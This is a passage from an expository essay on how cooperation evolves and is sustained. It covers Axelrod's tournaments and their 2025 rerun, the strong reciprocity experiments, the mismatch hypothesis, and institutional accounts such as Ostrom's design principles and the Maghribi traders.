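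Suppose the tit-for-tat players are so rare that the defectors hardly ever meet one, and so earn 0. If a fraction p of a tit-for-tat player's partners also play tit-for-tat, the player earns 10p − (1 − p) on average. This is more than 0 when p is above one eleventh, so even a tiny minority can outperform the defectors around it. As the minority grows, its members also meet each other by chance, and they gain more from this than the defectors gain from exploiting them. If the tendency to meet one's own kind stays at that level, tit-for-tat spreads from any starting share. A weaker tendency still lowers the share it needs to spread. If everyone draws 5 percent of their partners from their own kind and the rest at random, tit-for-tat spreads once it exceeds about 6 percent of the population.

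Axelrod did the same calculation with the payoffs of his own game, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. When δ is 0.9, it is enough for 5 percent of the cluster members' encounters to be with each other, but when δ is 0.5, more than a fifth must be.

Defectors cannot likewise invade a population of tit-for-tat players by arriving in a cluster. They earn 3 from each native and 0 from each other, both less than the 10 that natives earn from each other, so they do worse than the natives however tightly they cluster. Axelrod proved that clustering also fails against every other strategy that is never the first to defect and can resist a single invader.

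In nature, clusters can form from families, because relatives often live close together and, as Hamilton had already shown, have a reason to help each other. Axelrod's human example was the United States Senate, where members trade votes and favours and expect repayment. Early observers of Washington had found its politicians deceitful and unreliable. Axelrod suggested that the first clusters of reciprocity might have been small groups of representatives who lodged in the same boarding houses, or state delegations. This was a conjecture, and he had no record of the habit spreading from these groups.

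### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat's success against constant defection is little evidence of how it would fare in a population in which people use dozens of different strategies. To find out, Axelrod asked game theorists to send him computer programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He received fourteen entries from five disciplines. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself, and against a program that chose at random. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200.

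Tit-for-tat, the simplest program, won with an average score of 504. Anatol Rapoport, a psychologist and mathematician at the University of Toronto, had submitted it. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for a strategy that is never the first to defect, though some of them did defect first in the last few rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504, while the best of the others averaged 401. The nice programs did well mainly because they scored about 600 with each other. Grim trigger came last among them because it kept defecting against programs that defected once and then went back to cooperating.

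One match illustrates what happened to the greedier entries. A program by Johann Joss played tit-for-tat but defected 10 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated. Against tit-for-tat, its first unprovoked defection, in round 6, set off alternating retaliation. Its second, in round 25, led both programs to defect in every remaining round. Joss's program finished with 241 points and tit-for-tat with 236, though each could have scored close to 600 in a more cooperative match.

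Axelrod then published his analysis and invited new entries. He received 62 from six countries, submitted by professors as well as a ten-year-old computer hobbyist, and added the random program to make 63. This time no program could tell which round would be the last. Tit-for-tat won again, although the entrants knew it had won before.

Axelrod stressed that how well a strategy does depends on the strategies it meets, and his two tournaments show this. He had calculated that a more lenient program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first. Maynard Smith submitted it to the second, where it came twenty-fourth. Other entrants had expected leniency and written programs to exploit it. One of these never defected twice in a row, so Maynard Smith's program never retaliated against it.

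Axelrod also used the scores of every pair of programs to simulate later generations. He gave each program a number of copies proportional to its average score, recalculated the scores for the new mixture, and repeated this a thousand times. This is the replicator dynamics in discrete steps. The programs in the bottom third had virtually disappeared by the fiftieth generation. One program that exploited weak opponents had come eighth in the tournament. It grew for about 200 generations, until the programs it exploited became scarce, and was extinct by the thousandth. Tit-for-tat was then the most common program and was still growing faster than any other. But no new programs entered during the simulation, so it tested only how the shares of the existing ones would change.

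Axelrod turned the results into four pieces of advice: players should not envy a partner's success, be the first to defect, fail to return either cooperation or defection, or be too clever. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) count five lessons in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, because they separate readiness to retaliate from readiness to forgive. The advice about envy is the least obvious. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a match, because it never defects more often than the partner does. It won by bringing about matches in which both players scored well.

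### Why readers took it as an account of society

Axelrod had presented his work from the beginning as an answer to Hobbes. The abstract of *The emergence of cooperation among egoists* (Axelrod, 1981) describes the problem as cooperation in a world without central authority, and relates it to political philosophy, international politics, and economic and social exchange. Political scientists could use such a theory because no authority stands above sovereign states. Axelrod's opening examples included the American response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and pairs of countries that would both gain from removing trade barriers. He devoted a chapter to the tacit truces between soldiers in the trenches of the First World War.

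Economists recognised their own theory of repeated games in Axelrod's work, with an evolutionary mechanism added. In one of his business examples, even the best customers of a manufacturer that is failing start refusing to pay, because they no longer expect to need it. Biologists could apply the same reasoning to organisms without foresight. Axelrod and Hamilton suggested that bacteria which live harmlessly in the gut might turn dangerous when the gut is perforated, because their relationship with an injured host is likely to be shorter.

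The theory also required very little of people. Axelrod named several processes that could make successful strategies more common. A person may try different approaches and keep the one that works, or copy somebody who is doing better. A member of Congress who achieves nothing with colleagues may lose the seat to someone else. According to *Robert Axelrod on the evolution of cooperation*, a profile by his own school, the University of Michigan's Ford School, other scholars have cited this research tens of thousands of times, and it has appeared in 11 languages.

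These examples show that the model can describe a wide range of situations, but they are weaker evidence that it explains them. Axelrod did not estimate δ or the payoffs for the Senate, and he did not compare reciprocity with other reasons senators might keep their word, such as party pressure. The tournaments were the part of the argument that other researchers could check, but for a long time nobody did so systematically.

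### Rerunning the second tournament

The programs from the first tournament have not survived, but those from the second have been on a University of Michigan website since the 1990s. Knight and colleagues got the original code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times, because several programs make random choices and Axelrod's result was a single draw. Tit-for-tat won about 63 percent of the reruns. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in the original, won about 31 percent, so it might well have won the original with different random numbers. It plays much like tit-for-tat but can break out of a run of alternating retaliation, and it checks every 25 rounds whether its partner is worth cooperating with.

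The researchers then added up to four programs to the field from a modern collection of 209, trying every possible combination. Tit-for-tat still won most of the resulting tournaments, between 61 and 85 percent depending on how many programs they added. When they ran all 272 programs together, the best of the original entries, Borufsen's, came sixteenth. Most of the programs above it had been trained with evolutionary algorithms and similar methods.

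Knight and colleagues conclude that the original field was especially favourable to tit-for-tat. The entrants knew it had won the first tournament, so many of them wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it, and programs in the rerun cooperated in 75 percent of their moves. In his blog post *A new preprint* (2025), Knight writes that "generalising from that tournament is a mistake". He and his co-authors endorse a different set of lessons, two of which directly contradict Axelrod's. They advise players to be a little envious and consider it acceptable to be clever.

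Like Axelrod's, the results of their larger tournament depend on which programs happened to be in the collection, and the winners gained part of their lead by exploiting weak opponents. In Axelrod's simulated generations, a program that relied on weak opponents died out once those opponents had gone, so a high rank in one tournament does not establish that a strategy would spread. The top programs in the larger field did cooperate strongly with each other, however. The evidence is therefore better for reciprocity in some form than for tit-for-tat in particular.

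Mistakes hurt tit-for-tat as well. Knight and colleagues reran the original field with a 1 percent chance that any move would be reversed. Cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent of moves, and many middling programs rose to the top. Borufsen's program dropped to tenth but still finished ahead of tit-for-tat. The researchers note that the test is harsh, since the entrants might have planned for mistakes if Axelrod had announced them. In the field of 272, some of the old entries coped well, and the best of them came fifth with 1 percent errors and third with 5 percent.

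### Strategies that recover from mistakes

Tit-for-tat does badly when players make mistakes, because each player copies the other's last move even if it was an accident. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating until another accident, which is as likely to produce mutual defection as to restore cooperation. Over a long relationship, the four possible combinations of moves become equally common, however rare the mistakes are. In the donation game the average payoff is then (2 − 1 + 3 + 0)/4, or 1 point a round, half of what the players would earn without mistakes.

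The mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied two remedies in the early 1990s. One, generous tit-for-tat, always returns cooperation but answers defection with defection only some of the time. If both players forgive half of all defections, an accidental defection leads to one more on average. A player who forgives too often can be exploited. Helping means giving up 1 point now, but it raises the chance that the partner will help in the next round. If the partner forgives a fraction q of defections, that chance rises by 1 − q, which is worth 0.8 × 3 × (1 − q) points when δ is 0.8. Helping is worthwhile as long as this is at least 1, so the partner can safely forgive up to about 58 percent of defections.

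A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats his last move if he has just received help and changes it if he has not, regardless of who is to blame. Suppose two such players are cooperating and one defects by accident. He gets 3 points, so he defects again. His partner loses a point, so she switches to defection. Neither receives help in that round, so both return to cooperation two rounds after the mistake. This is the same punishment described earlier, in which both players defect for one round and then start afresh, and it deters defection under the same condition, that δ is at least one half.

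Both remedies make it harder for cooperation to start. The table gives the payoffs against constant defection at δ = 0.8, without errors, and the share of the population each strategy must exceed to spread. Each strategy earns 10 against itself.

| Strategy | Its payoff against a defector | The defector's payoff | Share it must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | −1 | 3 | 1/8 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | −2.8 | 8.3 | 5/8 |
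| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving half | −3 | 9 | 3/4 |

Neither win-stay, lose-shift nor generous tit-for-tat could easily establish itself in a population that mostly defects. Against players who always defect, win-stay, lose-shift cooperates every second round, and generous tit-for-tat keeps forgiving them. Both strategies do better where reciprocity is already common and accidents are the main problem. In simulations that Nowak and Sigmund published in 1992, defectors took over at first, a small remnant of tit-for-tat players then displaced them, and generous tit-for-tat eventually replaced tit-for-tat.

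## The view that people have social preferences that repetition cannot supply

Tit-for-tat and its more forgiving variants are worthwhile only among people who are likely to meet again. But people give up their seats to strangers on buses and send money to charities whose beneficiaries they will never meet. Bowles, Gintis and the economist Ernst Fehr, together with Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who study the evolution of culture, argue that repetition cannot explain such behavior. They cite experiments in which people cooperate with anonymous partners they will meet only once, and pay to punish those who do not cooperate. Selfish people would do neither, however much they valued the future, because neither would benefit them later. The researchers conclude that people care about more than their own gain, and attribute this to culture and competition between groups.

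Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, describe a disposition they call strong reciprocity. A strong reciprocator repays kindness and punishes people who break norms of cooperation or fairness, at her own expense and with no prospect of a later return. A selfish person can play tit-for-tat, retaliating by withholding help, which saves her money, whereas a strong reciprocator will spend money to make a cheat poorer.

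Economists represent such motives by changing what counts as a payoff. In a theory that Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, people dislike inequality. Each person subtracts from her own earnings α times the amount by which she is behind the other player, or β times the amount by which she is ahead. Suppose she plays the donation game once, with b = 3 and c = 1. If she defects against a cooperator, she gets 3 and leaves him with −1, so she is 4 ahead and values the outcome at 3 − 4β. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 to her, so she is willing to cooperate if β is at least one quarter. Against a defector she still defects, because cooperating would leave her both poorer and behind. When two such people play once, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria.

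### Experiments with strangers

Much of the early evidence came from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount. Guala (2010) reports in *Reciprocity* that proposers in North America and western Europe offer 30 to 40 percent on average, that the most common offer is an equal split, and that responders reject offers below 30 percent about half the time. Higher stakes make little difference. Fehr and Henrich cite an experiment in Indonesia in which the sum equaled three months' income for the players.

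Experimenters have also run one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in which the second player chooses after seeing the first player's move, and so can exploit the first without risk. Between 40 and 60 percent of second movers return cooperation, and often a similar share never do. On this evidence, strong reciprocity describes perhaps half of people.

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether people would also pay to punish free-riders. They had 112 students in Zurich play in groups of four. In each period, every student received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a common project, which paid each member 0.4 tokens for every token contributed. If all four gave everything, each finished with 32 tokens, and if nobody gave anything, each kept 20. A student who gave nothing while the other three gave everything would get 44 and leave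 them with 24 each.

In one version, students saw what each group member had contributed and could then assign punishment points. Each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings for that period. Three points would cut a free-rider's earnings from 44 tokens to 30.8, less than the 32 he would have had by contributing, and would cost the punisher 4 tokens. A single punisher could make free-riding unprofitable, but a selfish student would leave someone else to pay for it. Everyone knew that each version would last exactly ten periods, so backward induction predicts that selfish students would neither punish nor contribute.

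The experimenters kept some groups together for all ten periods and reshuffled the others after every period. Even in the fixed groups, the screen listed the other members' contributions in random order, so nobody could build a personal reputation. The table shows the average contribution out of 20 tokens.

| | Without punishment, all periods | Without punishment, final period | With punishment, all periods | With punishment, final period |
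|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled groups | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

One of the fixed groups contributed nothing in the last period without punishment and everything in the last period with punishment. Fehr and Gächter also ran a version in which nobody could meet the same person twice. Students in that version contributed and punished about as much as those in the reshuffled groups.

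Students who contributed further below the others' average received more punishment, and most of them gave more in the next period. Some sessions began with ten periods without punishment. Contributions then jumped in the first period that allowed it, before anyone had been punished, so the students must have expected others to punish. Punishment was expensive because it reduced the earnings of both the punisher and the punished. Fixed groups earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth period on, but reshuffled groups did so only in the last two periods.

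Punishment of this kind also solves a problem that repeated-game strategies have in groups. In a pair, a player who withholds help hurts only the cheat, but Bowles and Gintis point out that withholding contributions in a larger group also hurts the people who cooperated. Strong reciprocators can avoid this by punishing only the cheat.

### Why contributions decline

Without punishment, contributions fall in almost every experiment of this type. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve experiments in which people gave 40 to 60 percent of their tokens at first, but 73 percent of people gave nothing in the final period. Binmore puts that last figure at 90 percent and considers the decline the main result. More than half of newcomers to the prisoner's dilemma cooperate. He thinks that they, like the Orma, are applying a norm from their repeated dealings at home, and that they learn with experience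 that it does not pay in the laboratory. On this account, a newcomer's generosity is not evidence about preferences, because newcomers are not yet maximizing anything.

Fehr and Henrich explain the decline in contributions without appealing to learning. They cite an experiment in which about half the subjects would contribute if others did, though most of these gave somewhat less than the others' average, and about 30 percent gave nothing whatever the others did. Suppose three members of a group of four give 10 tokens at first and then match the group's average from the previous period, while the fourth never gives. The average falls from 7.5 tokens in the first period to 5.6 in the second and below 1 by the ninth, even though three of the four are willing to cooperate throughout.

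The jump in contributions when punishment became possible favours Fehr and Henrich. If the students had learned only that generosity does not pay, they had little reason to expect anyone to spend tokens on punishing a free-rider. Binmore answers that slight anger with free-riders is enough to explain the punishment, and cites a model by Jakub Steiner in which players punish only the worst free-rider. They share the cost, so each pays very little, and nobody wants to be the only free-rider because he would certainly be the worst. In Binmore's own model of a labour market, one player in eight is a committed reciprocator, and selfish players find it profitable to imitate them until the last few rounds.

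These models allow for social preferences in some people but leave open how common and how strong they are. Binmore traces the small sacrifices people make for strangers to ancestral hunter-gatherer groups, in which everyone was related to some degree.

Binmore's criticism of the theory of inequality aversion is more damaging. Fehr and Schmidt said they had estimated α and β from ultimatum games and used them to predict behaviour in other games. Avner Shaked objected that the ultimatum data only narrowed the values to a range, and Fehr and Schmidt replied that they had picked 0.6 for β because it "seemed more plausible to us". Binmore's own experiments with a two-stage ultimatum game produced results that no preferences depending only on the two players' earnings could explain. The formula therefore illustrates how a social preference could support cooperation, but it is a poor guide to behaviour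 in a game nobody has tried yet.

Behaviour in the ordinary ultimatum game is harder to explain by learning, because it changes little over ten or so rounds. Binmore points out that every possible division of the money is a Nash equilibrium. If responders will reject anything below 40 percent, proposers do best to offer 40, and responders then seldom have to reject anything. A norm brought in from outside the experiment can therefore persist, because following it costs almost nothing, though a responder who does reject a stranger's offer still gives up money.

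### The same games in fifteen societies

Most subjects in these experiments were students in rich countries, so Henrich, Boyd, Bowles, Fehr, Gintis and Colin Camerer organised a project in which anthropologists ran the games in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Behaviour in the ultimatum game varied far more across these societies than among students. Guala reports that the most common offer was about 30 percent among the Au of Papua New Guinea, 20 percent among the Hadza of East Africa and 15 percent among the Machiguenga of Peru, compared with half in most Western countries. Henrich and his colleagues found that people offered more in societies that traded more in markets and gained more from working together.

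The organisers concluded that societies develop different norms of fairness and that people enforce them by punishing others at a cost to themselves. Binmore instead argues from the same data that if a preference fitted to one society cannot predict how people in another will play, the games measure local habits. The Orma are again his example, and the organisers later wrote that play often reflects everyday life. As far as Binmore can tell, nobody in these societies played the same game twice, so the project could not show whether people would remain generous as they gained experience.

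*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* describes a later round of experiments, which used more standardised methods with 1,762 adults from fifteen populations on five continents. This round added a game in which a bystander can pay to punish someone for treating a third person unfairly. Some patterns of punishment were consistent across all the populations. Willingness to punish a stranger in an experiment is therefore not limited to Western students, but these results do not show how much people anywhere rely on such punishment in daily life.

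### Punishment outside the laboratory

Guala, a philosopher of economics, accepts that the experiments reveal real motives but doubts that costly punishment is what holds societies together. Several advocates of strong reciprocity have written that it did so among foragers. Guala checked their references and found that the cited studies of small societies did not support the claim.

The anthropologist Polly Wiessner made the most systematic search for punishment that harms the punisher, using a record of 171 episodes of punishment among the Ju/'hoansi, foragers in Botswana. The punisher suffered some harm in 8 percent of the episodes, counting a broken friendship or the departure of a group member as harm. Only 2 percent of the episodes led to a physical confrontation. None of the episodes that harmed the punisher concerned free-riding or the sharing of food.

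Small societies have less burdensome ways to deal with offenders. The Hadza respond to a stingy companion by moving camp. In the Chaldean community in Detroit, people punish serious offences with gossip, which damages the offender's reputation without exposing anyone to his anger. Among the Mbuti of the Congo, who hunt by driving animals into a line of nets, a man named Cephu secretly put his net in front of everyone else's and caught the first animal. The other hunters ridiculed him on the way home, and then the whole camp confronted him at a meeting, so the burden of accusing him did not fall on one person.

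The design of the experiments may explain some of the difference. In most of them, the person punished cannot retaliate. When experimenters allow retaliation, people avenge about a quarter of the punishments, cooperation declines much as it does without punishment, and players earn some of the lowest totals recorded in public goods games. Guala thinks that spontaneous punishment outside the laboratory would often lead to feuds, and that small societies work hard to prevent it.

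The field evidence does not refute strong reciprocity. People seldom have to carry out a threat that works, and the fixed groups in Zurich punished much less once contributions had risen. Guala also admits that small societies are a poor test, because their members meet constantly and a punisher may later make up for what he lost by punishing. This is a problem for the advocates too, because foraging bands are their favourite example outside the laboratory, and repeated games can easily explain cooperation there.

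### Whether kindness to strangers is a mistake

Even if people treat strangers better than is in their own interest, reciprocity between regular partners may still be the ultimate cause. Some evolutionary psychologists argue that our ancestors lived in small groups of relatives and familiar partners, where kindness usually brought a return, and that the instincts we inherited from them make us kind to strangers even when we gain nothing by it. This is the mismatch hypothesis, which its critics call the "big mistake" hypothesis.

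Henrich (2003), in *Cultural group selection, coevolutionary processes and large-scale cooperation*, calls the idea that foragers never met strangers an anthropological myth. He adds that other primates also live in small groups but do not extend their cooperation when zoos put them in large ones. Fehr and Henrich argue that people also distinguish single from repeated encounters too well to confuse them. In one ultimatum experiment, 82 percent of responders held out for more when future proposers could see their record. After another experiment, 96 percent of 120 subjects said they had believed the experimenters' assurances about anonymity and new partners.

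This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people may treat regular partners better than strangers and still treat strangers better than is in their own interest. Price (2012) adds in *Group Selection Theories are Now More Sophisticated, but are They More Predictive?*, which reviews a book by Bowles and Gintis, that the instincts involved may not follow conscious belief. Our ancestors could be sure of being unobserved only in places like the middle of a forest, whereas a laboratory is full of other people and the researchers record every choice.

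A version that Andrew Delton, Max Krasnow, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed in 2011 requires only that people in the past could not be certain whether they would meet someone again, not that they never met strangers. With the payoffs used so far, defecting against a tit-for-tat player in a one-shot game gains 1 point. If the game continues with δ = 0.8, a player who keeps defecting gets 3 points instead of 10. Mistaking a long relationship for a single meeting thus loses seven times as many points as the opposite mistake, and helping first is the better choice if the chance of a continuing relationship is above one in eight. If only half of potential partners play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, the chance must be above one in four. Delton and his colleagues simulated such populations and found that selection could favour cooperation even in encounters that turned out to be one-shot.

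Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, find the idea plausible but describe a serious objection by Luke McNally and Colby Tanner. The simulated players could not change strategy, so a defector went on defecting even when the game continued, and a tit-for-tat player never forgave. A player who defects at first but switches to cooperation once he realises that the relationship will last gets 8.6 points against tit-for-tat instead of 10. With that option available, opening with help is better only if the chance of meeting again is above 42 percent. If the partner also forgives half of all defections, the threshold rises to 83 percent. In Matthew Zefferman's simulations with repentant and forgiving strategies, the advantage of helping strangers shrank greatly and in some cases reversed.

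Zefferman also rejects the assumption that cooperation is the best move in a repeated game. It is best against tit-for-tat, but a player who opens with help among constant defectors loses a point however long the relationship lasts. Repeated games have many equilibria, so different ancestral groups would have settled into different ones, and no fixed opening move would have suited them all. Learning the local custom would have served people better than cooperating automatically. This objection undermines the mismatch hypothesis as an explanation of kindness in particular, because the local custom might just as well be unkind.

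### Culture and competition between groups

If groups settle into different customs, competition between the groups can determine which customs survive. Henrich starts from a general condition for the spread of altruism, a version of the rule that Hamilton devised for relatives:

rB > C.

C is the cost to the altruist, B is the benefit that group members get from having altruists among them, and r measures how well being an altruist predicts being grouped with other altruists. Kinship and reciprocity can both keep r high. In the donation game, r has to exceed one third, the ratio of cost to benefit, which is also the threshold for δ. If groups are very different from each other, altruists tend to live with altruists and r is high. If people move between groups at random, r falls to zero.

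Migration makes selection between groups a weak force in genetic evolution, because newcomers bring their genes with them and the groups become alike. But newcomers often adopt the customs of the group they join, so cultural differences can last. Groups with more cooperative customs may then grow faster or defeat their neighbours, and others may copy them. Simulations suggest that this process can spread cooperation under favourable conditions. Henrich argues that it also selects among equilibria, which Bowles and Gintis say the folk theorem does not do. Once cooperative customs are widespread, people who readily adopt them do better than people who keep getting punished, so natural selection may also favour genes for social preferences.

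Critics doubt several of these steps. The argument depends on people copying the majority even when this harms their own interests, but Raihani and Bshary cite evidence that people copy selectively, when it benefits them. Some mathematical models suggest that a tendency to conform makes it harder for costly help to spread. The differences between societies may also be smaller than they seem. Later fieldwork found that communities within one culture can differ as much as the cultures compared in earlier studies, many of which sampled only one or a few communities per culture. Price adds that theories based on individual advantage have so far predicted more, for example that people monitor free-riders and cooperate more when someone is watching. He allows that a theory combining the individual and group levels might eventually do better.

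Raihani and Bshary raise a further problem with using the laboratory results as evidence. Competition between groups should make people generous to members of their own group and indifferent or hostile to outsiders. An anonymous player has no particular reason to think the other players belong to her group, yet she often cooperates with them.

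## The view that institutions make large-scale cooperation possible

Many dealings between strangers take place under rules that somebody enforces. A shopper in a large city eats food grown and packed by people she will never meet. She need not rely on their generosity, because inspectors and courts can penalise anyone who sells her something harmful. The economist Douglass North and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom both made such rules central to their work on cooperation. North defined institutions as the rules of the game that people devise, including customs and taboos as well as laws. On this view, people in a large society cooperate because they, or others before them, made rules that changed their incentives.

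In the donation game, a defector saves 1 point whatever his partner does. If a group appoints an inspector who catches half of all defections and fines the culprit 3 points each time, the average fine for defecting is 1.5 points. That is more than the defector saves, so even selfish strangers who meet once will help each other. Everyone earns 2 points instead of 0, and would still be better off after paying half a point per round for the inspector. But each person would prefer the others to pay him, and nothing in this arrangement gives the inspector a reason to do his job.

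Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann, in *Cooperation in large-scale human societies* (2021), divide an institution into two linked games. In the political game, people settle on rules by bargaining, voting or trial and error. In the economic game, they trade and contribute to joint projects under those rules. Their "institutional path hypothesis" is that people kept cooperating as societies grew because they repeatedly revised the rules so that cooperation was still in their own interest. The main alternative theory is that competition between groups spread a willingness among people to cooperate even when it leaves them worse off.

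Powers and colleagues start from the similarity between small and large societies. Both have to make exchange safe and get people to contribute to common projects, but in a large society one person's contribution makes hardly any difference and the return may take years. Genes have had little time to change human psychology since farming began. If people respond mainly to their own payoffs, as Powers and colleagues conclude from the experimental literature, the rules must have changed instead. They cite the Ache, a foraging people who took up farming and voted at local meetings to move fields from public to private ownership. They also compare the roughly 120 rules of the Kapauku of New Guinea with the 40,000 new laws that took effect in the United States in 2014. That comparison is crude, because it sets all of one society's rules against a single year's additions in another. The claim that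 people respond mainly to their own payoffs is a weaker step in the argument, because Fehr and Henrich interpret much of the same experimental evidence differently.

Powers and colleagues suggest that researchers could settle the matter by finding out whether people who monitor and punish others gain from doing so. They do not assume that the resulting rules are good, since those with the most power in the political game can bias the rules in their own favour, as the rulers of ancient Egypt did.

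### School fees, loans and online sales

The Kenyan schools that Miguel and Gugerty studied had rules of this kind, since parents owed fees and a committee collected them. Wolitzky adds that committees in ethnically mixed areas were less likely to urge late payers to pay promptly or to recommend a visit from the village chief. Residents there also took worse care of their wells. The fee rule therefore raised more money where neighbours were willing to enforce it.

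People might instead care less about the children of other ethnic groups. James Habyarimana and his colleagues tested this in Kampala, Uganda, by having subjects divide money with another person who had no say in the split. When givers were anonymous, they were as generous to other groups as to their own. They favoured their own group only when the recipient could identify them. The researchers infer that givers feared later punishment from their own group. Embarrassment would produce the same pattern, but caring less about other groups would not.

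In two shantytowns in Lima, Dean Karlan and his colleagues studied lending that depended on friendship. In their model, a borrower who defaults loses the friendships that secured the loan. Suppose Ana wants to borrow from Bruno. Her friendship with Bruno is worth 40 to her, her friendship with Carla is worth 100, and Carla's friendship with Bruno is worth 30. Bruno can safely lend Ana 70, which is 40 because of their own friendship and 30 because Carla vouches for her. A closer friendship between Ana and Carla would not raise this limit, because the amount that a chain of friends can secure depends on the weakest friendship in it.

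Karlan's team asked residents whom they spent most time with and which friends they had borrowed from in the past year. As the model predicts, indirect ties mattered about as much as direct ones, and the value of a chain of friends depended largely on its weakest link. Time spent together is an imperfect measure, since people may also know better which of their close friends are reliable. The Lima lenders lent without a formal institution, but someone with no chain of friends to the lender could not borrow.

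The auction site eBay replaced chains of friends with a public record. Buyers and sellers may live thousands of miles apart and deal with each other only once, but a buyer who feels cheated can leave a bad rating that later customers will see. For this to work, people have to rate honestly. At first both sides rated each other, and Gary Bolton and two colleagues found strong signs of retaliation in transactions from 2006 and 2007. Sellers tended to post their rating soon after the buyer had, especially when both ratings were negative. A cheated buyer therefore had a reason to keep quiet. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings, probably for this reason.

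New identities are a harder problem because they are so easy to create. In the donation game at δ = 0.8, an honest member who always meets cooperators earns 10. If a cheat can return in the next round under a new name and receive the same trust, he can take 3 points every round, worth 15, and nobody has a reason to stay honest. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied a remedy in which newcomers pay dues. If established members refuse to help a newcomer in his first round but still expect help from him, he loses 1 point in that round and earns 2 in each later one, so his position is worth 7. A member who cheats and re-enters gets 3 now and the newcomer's position one round later. Together these are worth 8.6, less than the 10 he would earn by staying honest.

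But honest newcomers pay the same dues as cheats who return under new names. Friedman and Resnick also proved that if players sometimes make mistakes and can change pseudonyms for free, their payoffs stay below a fixed limit, however much they value the future.

### Ostrom's principles for shared resources

It is hard to keep people out of fisheries, forests and irrigation canals, and whatever one person takes from them is no longer there for others. Until the 1980s many scholars assumed that users could not manage such resources themselves, and recommended state control or private ownership. Ostrom examined communities that had managed theirs for generations. She looked for specific rules that the successful ones shared but found none, so in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she proposed eight more general "design principles" instead.

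Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás coded 91 later studies and the 77 cases they described in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010). They split three of the principles in two. For each principle, the table gives how many communities succeeded when they met it and how many succeeded when they did not. Many case descriptions did not cover every principle, so the totals differ between principles.

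| Condition | Successes where it held | Successes where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Users' benefits match what they contribute | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Someone monitors use | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
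| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties start small and rise | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap local means of settling disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government accepts users' right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Small groups nested within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

The accountability of monitors has the strongest support. Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal with hired guards. In Jylachitti, each household contributed to the guards' pay and villagers supervised their work. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, the villagers had no part in supervising them, and people were taking too much wood by the end of the study. Monitoring sometimes takes almost no effort. In one Peruvian irrigation system, farmers water one section of land at a time, so everyone can see who is taking water.

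These counts are correlations, and some of the causation may run the other way. A study of 95 community forests in India found that forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards after trouble had begun. Other critics find the principles too rigid. Herders in the Sahel share overlapping zones and negotiate access as the need arises, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of clear boundaries. In the Nkayi district of Zimbabwe, villagers would rather spend time reaching a consensus on water than impose penalties.

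The principles identify conditions under which neighbours who deal with each other repeatedly can keep an agreement, so they fit the repeated-game view well. But Ostrom described the people in her theory as "fallible, norm-adopting individuals" rather than assuming they were selfish, and she thought that good rules work by letting trust grow.

Her experiments with James Walker and Roy Gardner also suggest that people need more than the means to punish. Groups of eight students shared a resource, and when they could neither talk nor fine each other, they overused it even more than the equilibrium predicts. When they could pay to fine each other, they used the resource better but spent so much on fines that they ended up poorer. Groups who could talk and then chose to adopt fines earned about 90 percent of the maximum after subtracting the fines.

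### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical test concerns Jewish merchants from the western Muslim world who traded across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Their letters survived in a synagogue storeroom in Old Cairo. A merchant in Old Cairo could send goods to an agent in Palermo, who could sell them, report a lower price and keep the difference. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that courts could do little about this and that the traders instead relied on a "coalition" whose members hired only each other as agents and refused to hire anyone who had cheated another member.

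Greif also explained why a merchant whom the agent had never harmed would join the boycott. An agent in good standing who cheats loses the business of every merchant in the group. An agent whom the others already shun has much less to lose, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest. Avoiding him is therefore in the merchant's own interest, even if past cheating reveals nothing about the agent's character.

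The World Bank opened its *World Development Report* for 2002 with these traders, and economists cited them as evidence that private networks can replace a legal system. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008), Edwards and Ogilvie found that the traders often formed legal partnerships and used both Jewish and Muslim courts. Jewish officials could hand a defaulting debtor over to the Muslim authorities. In the version published in 2012, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that a loose network of trusted associates helped to enforce agreements, but deny that it was an exclusive coalition. They conclude that the traders combined reputation and law much as European merchants did.

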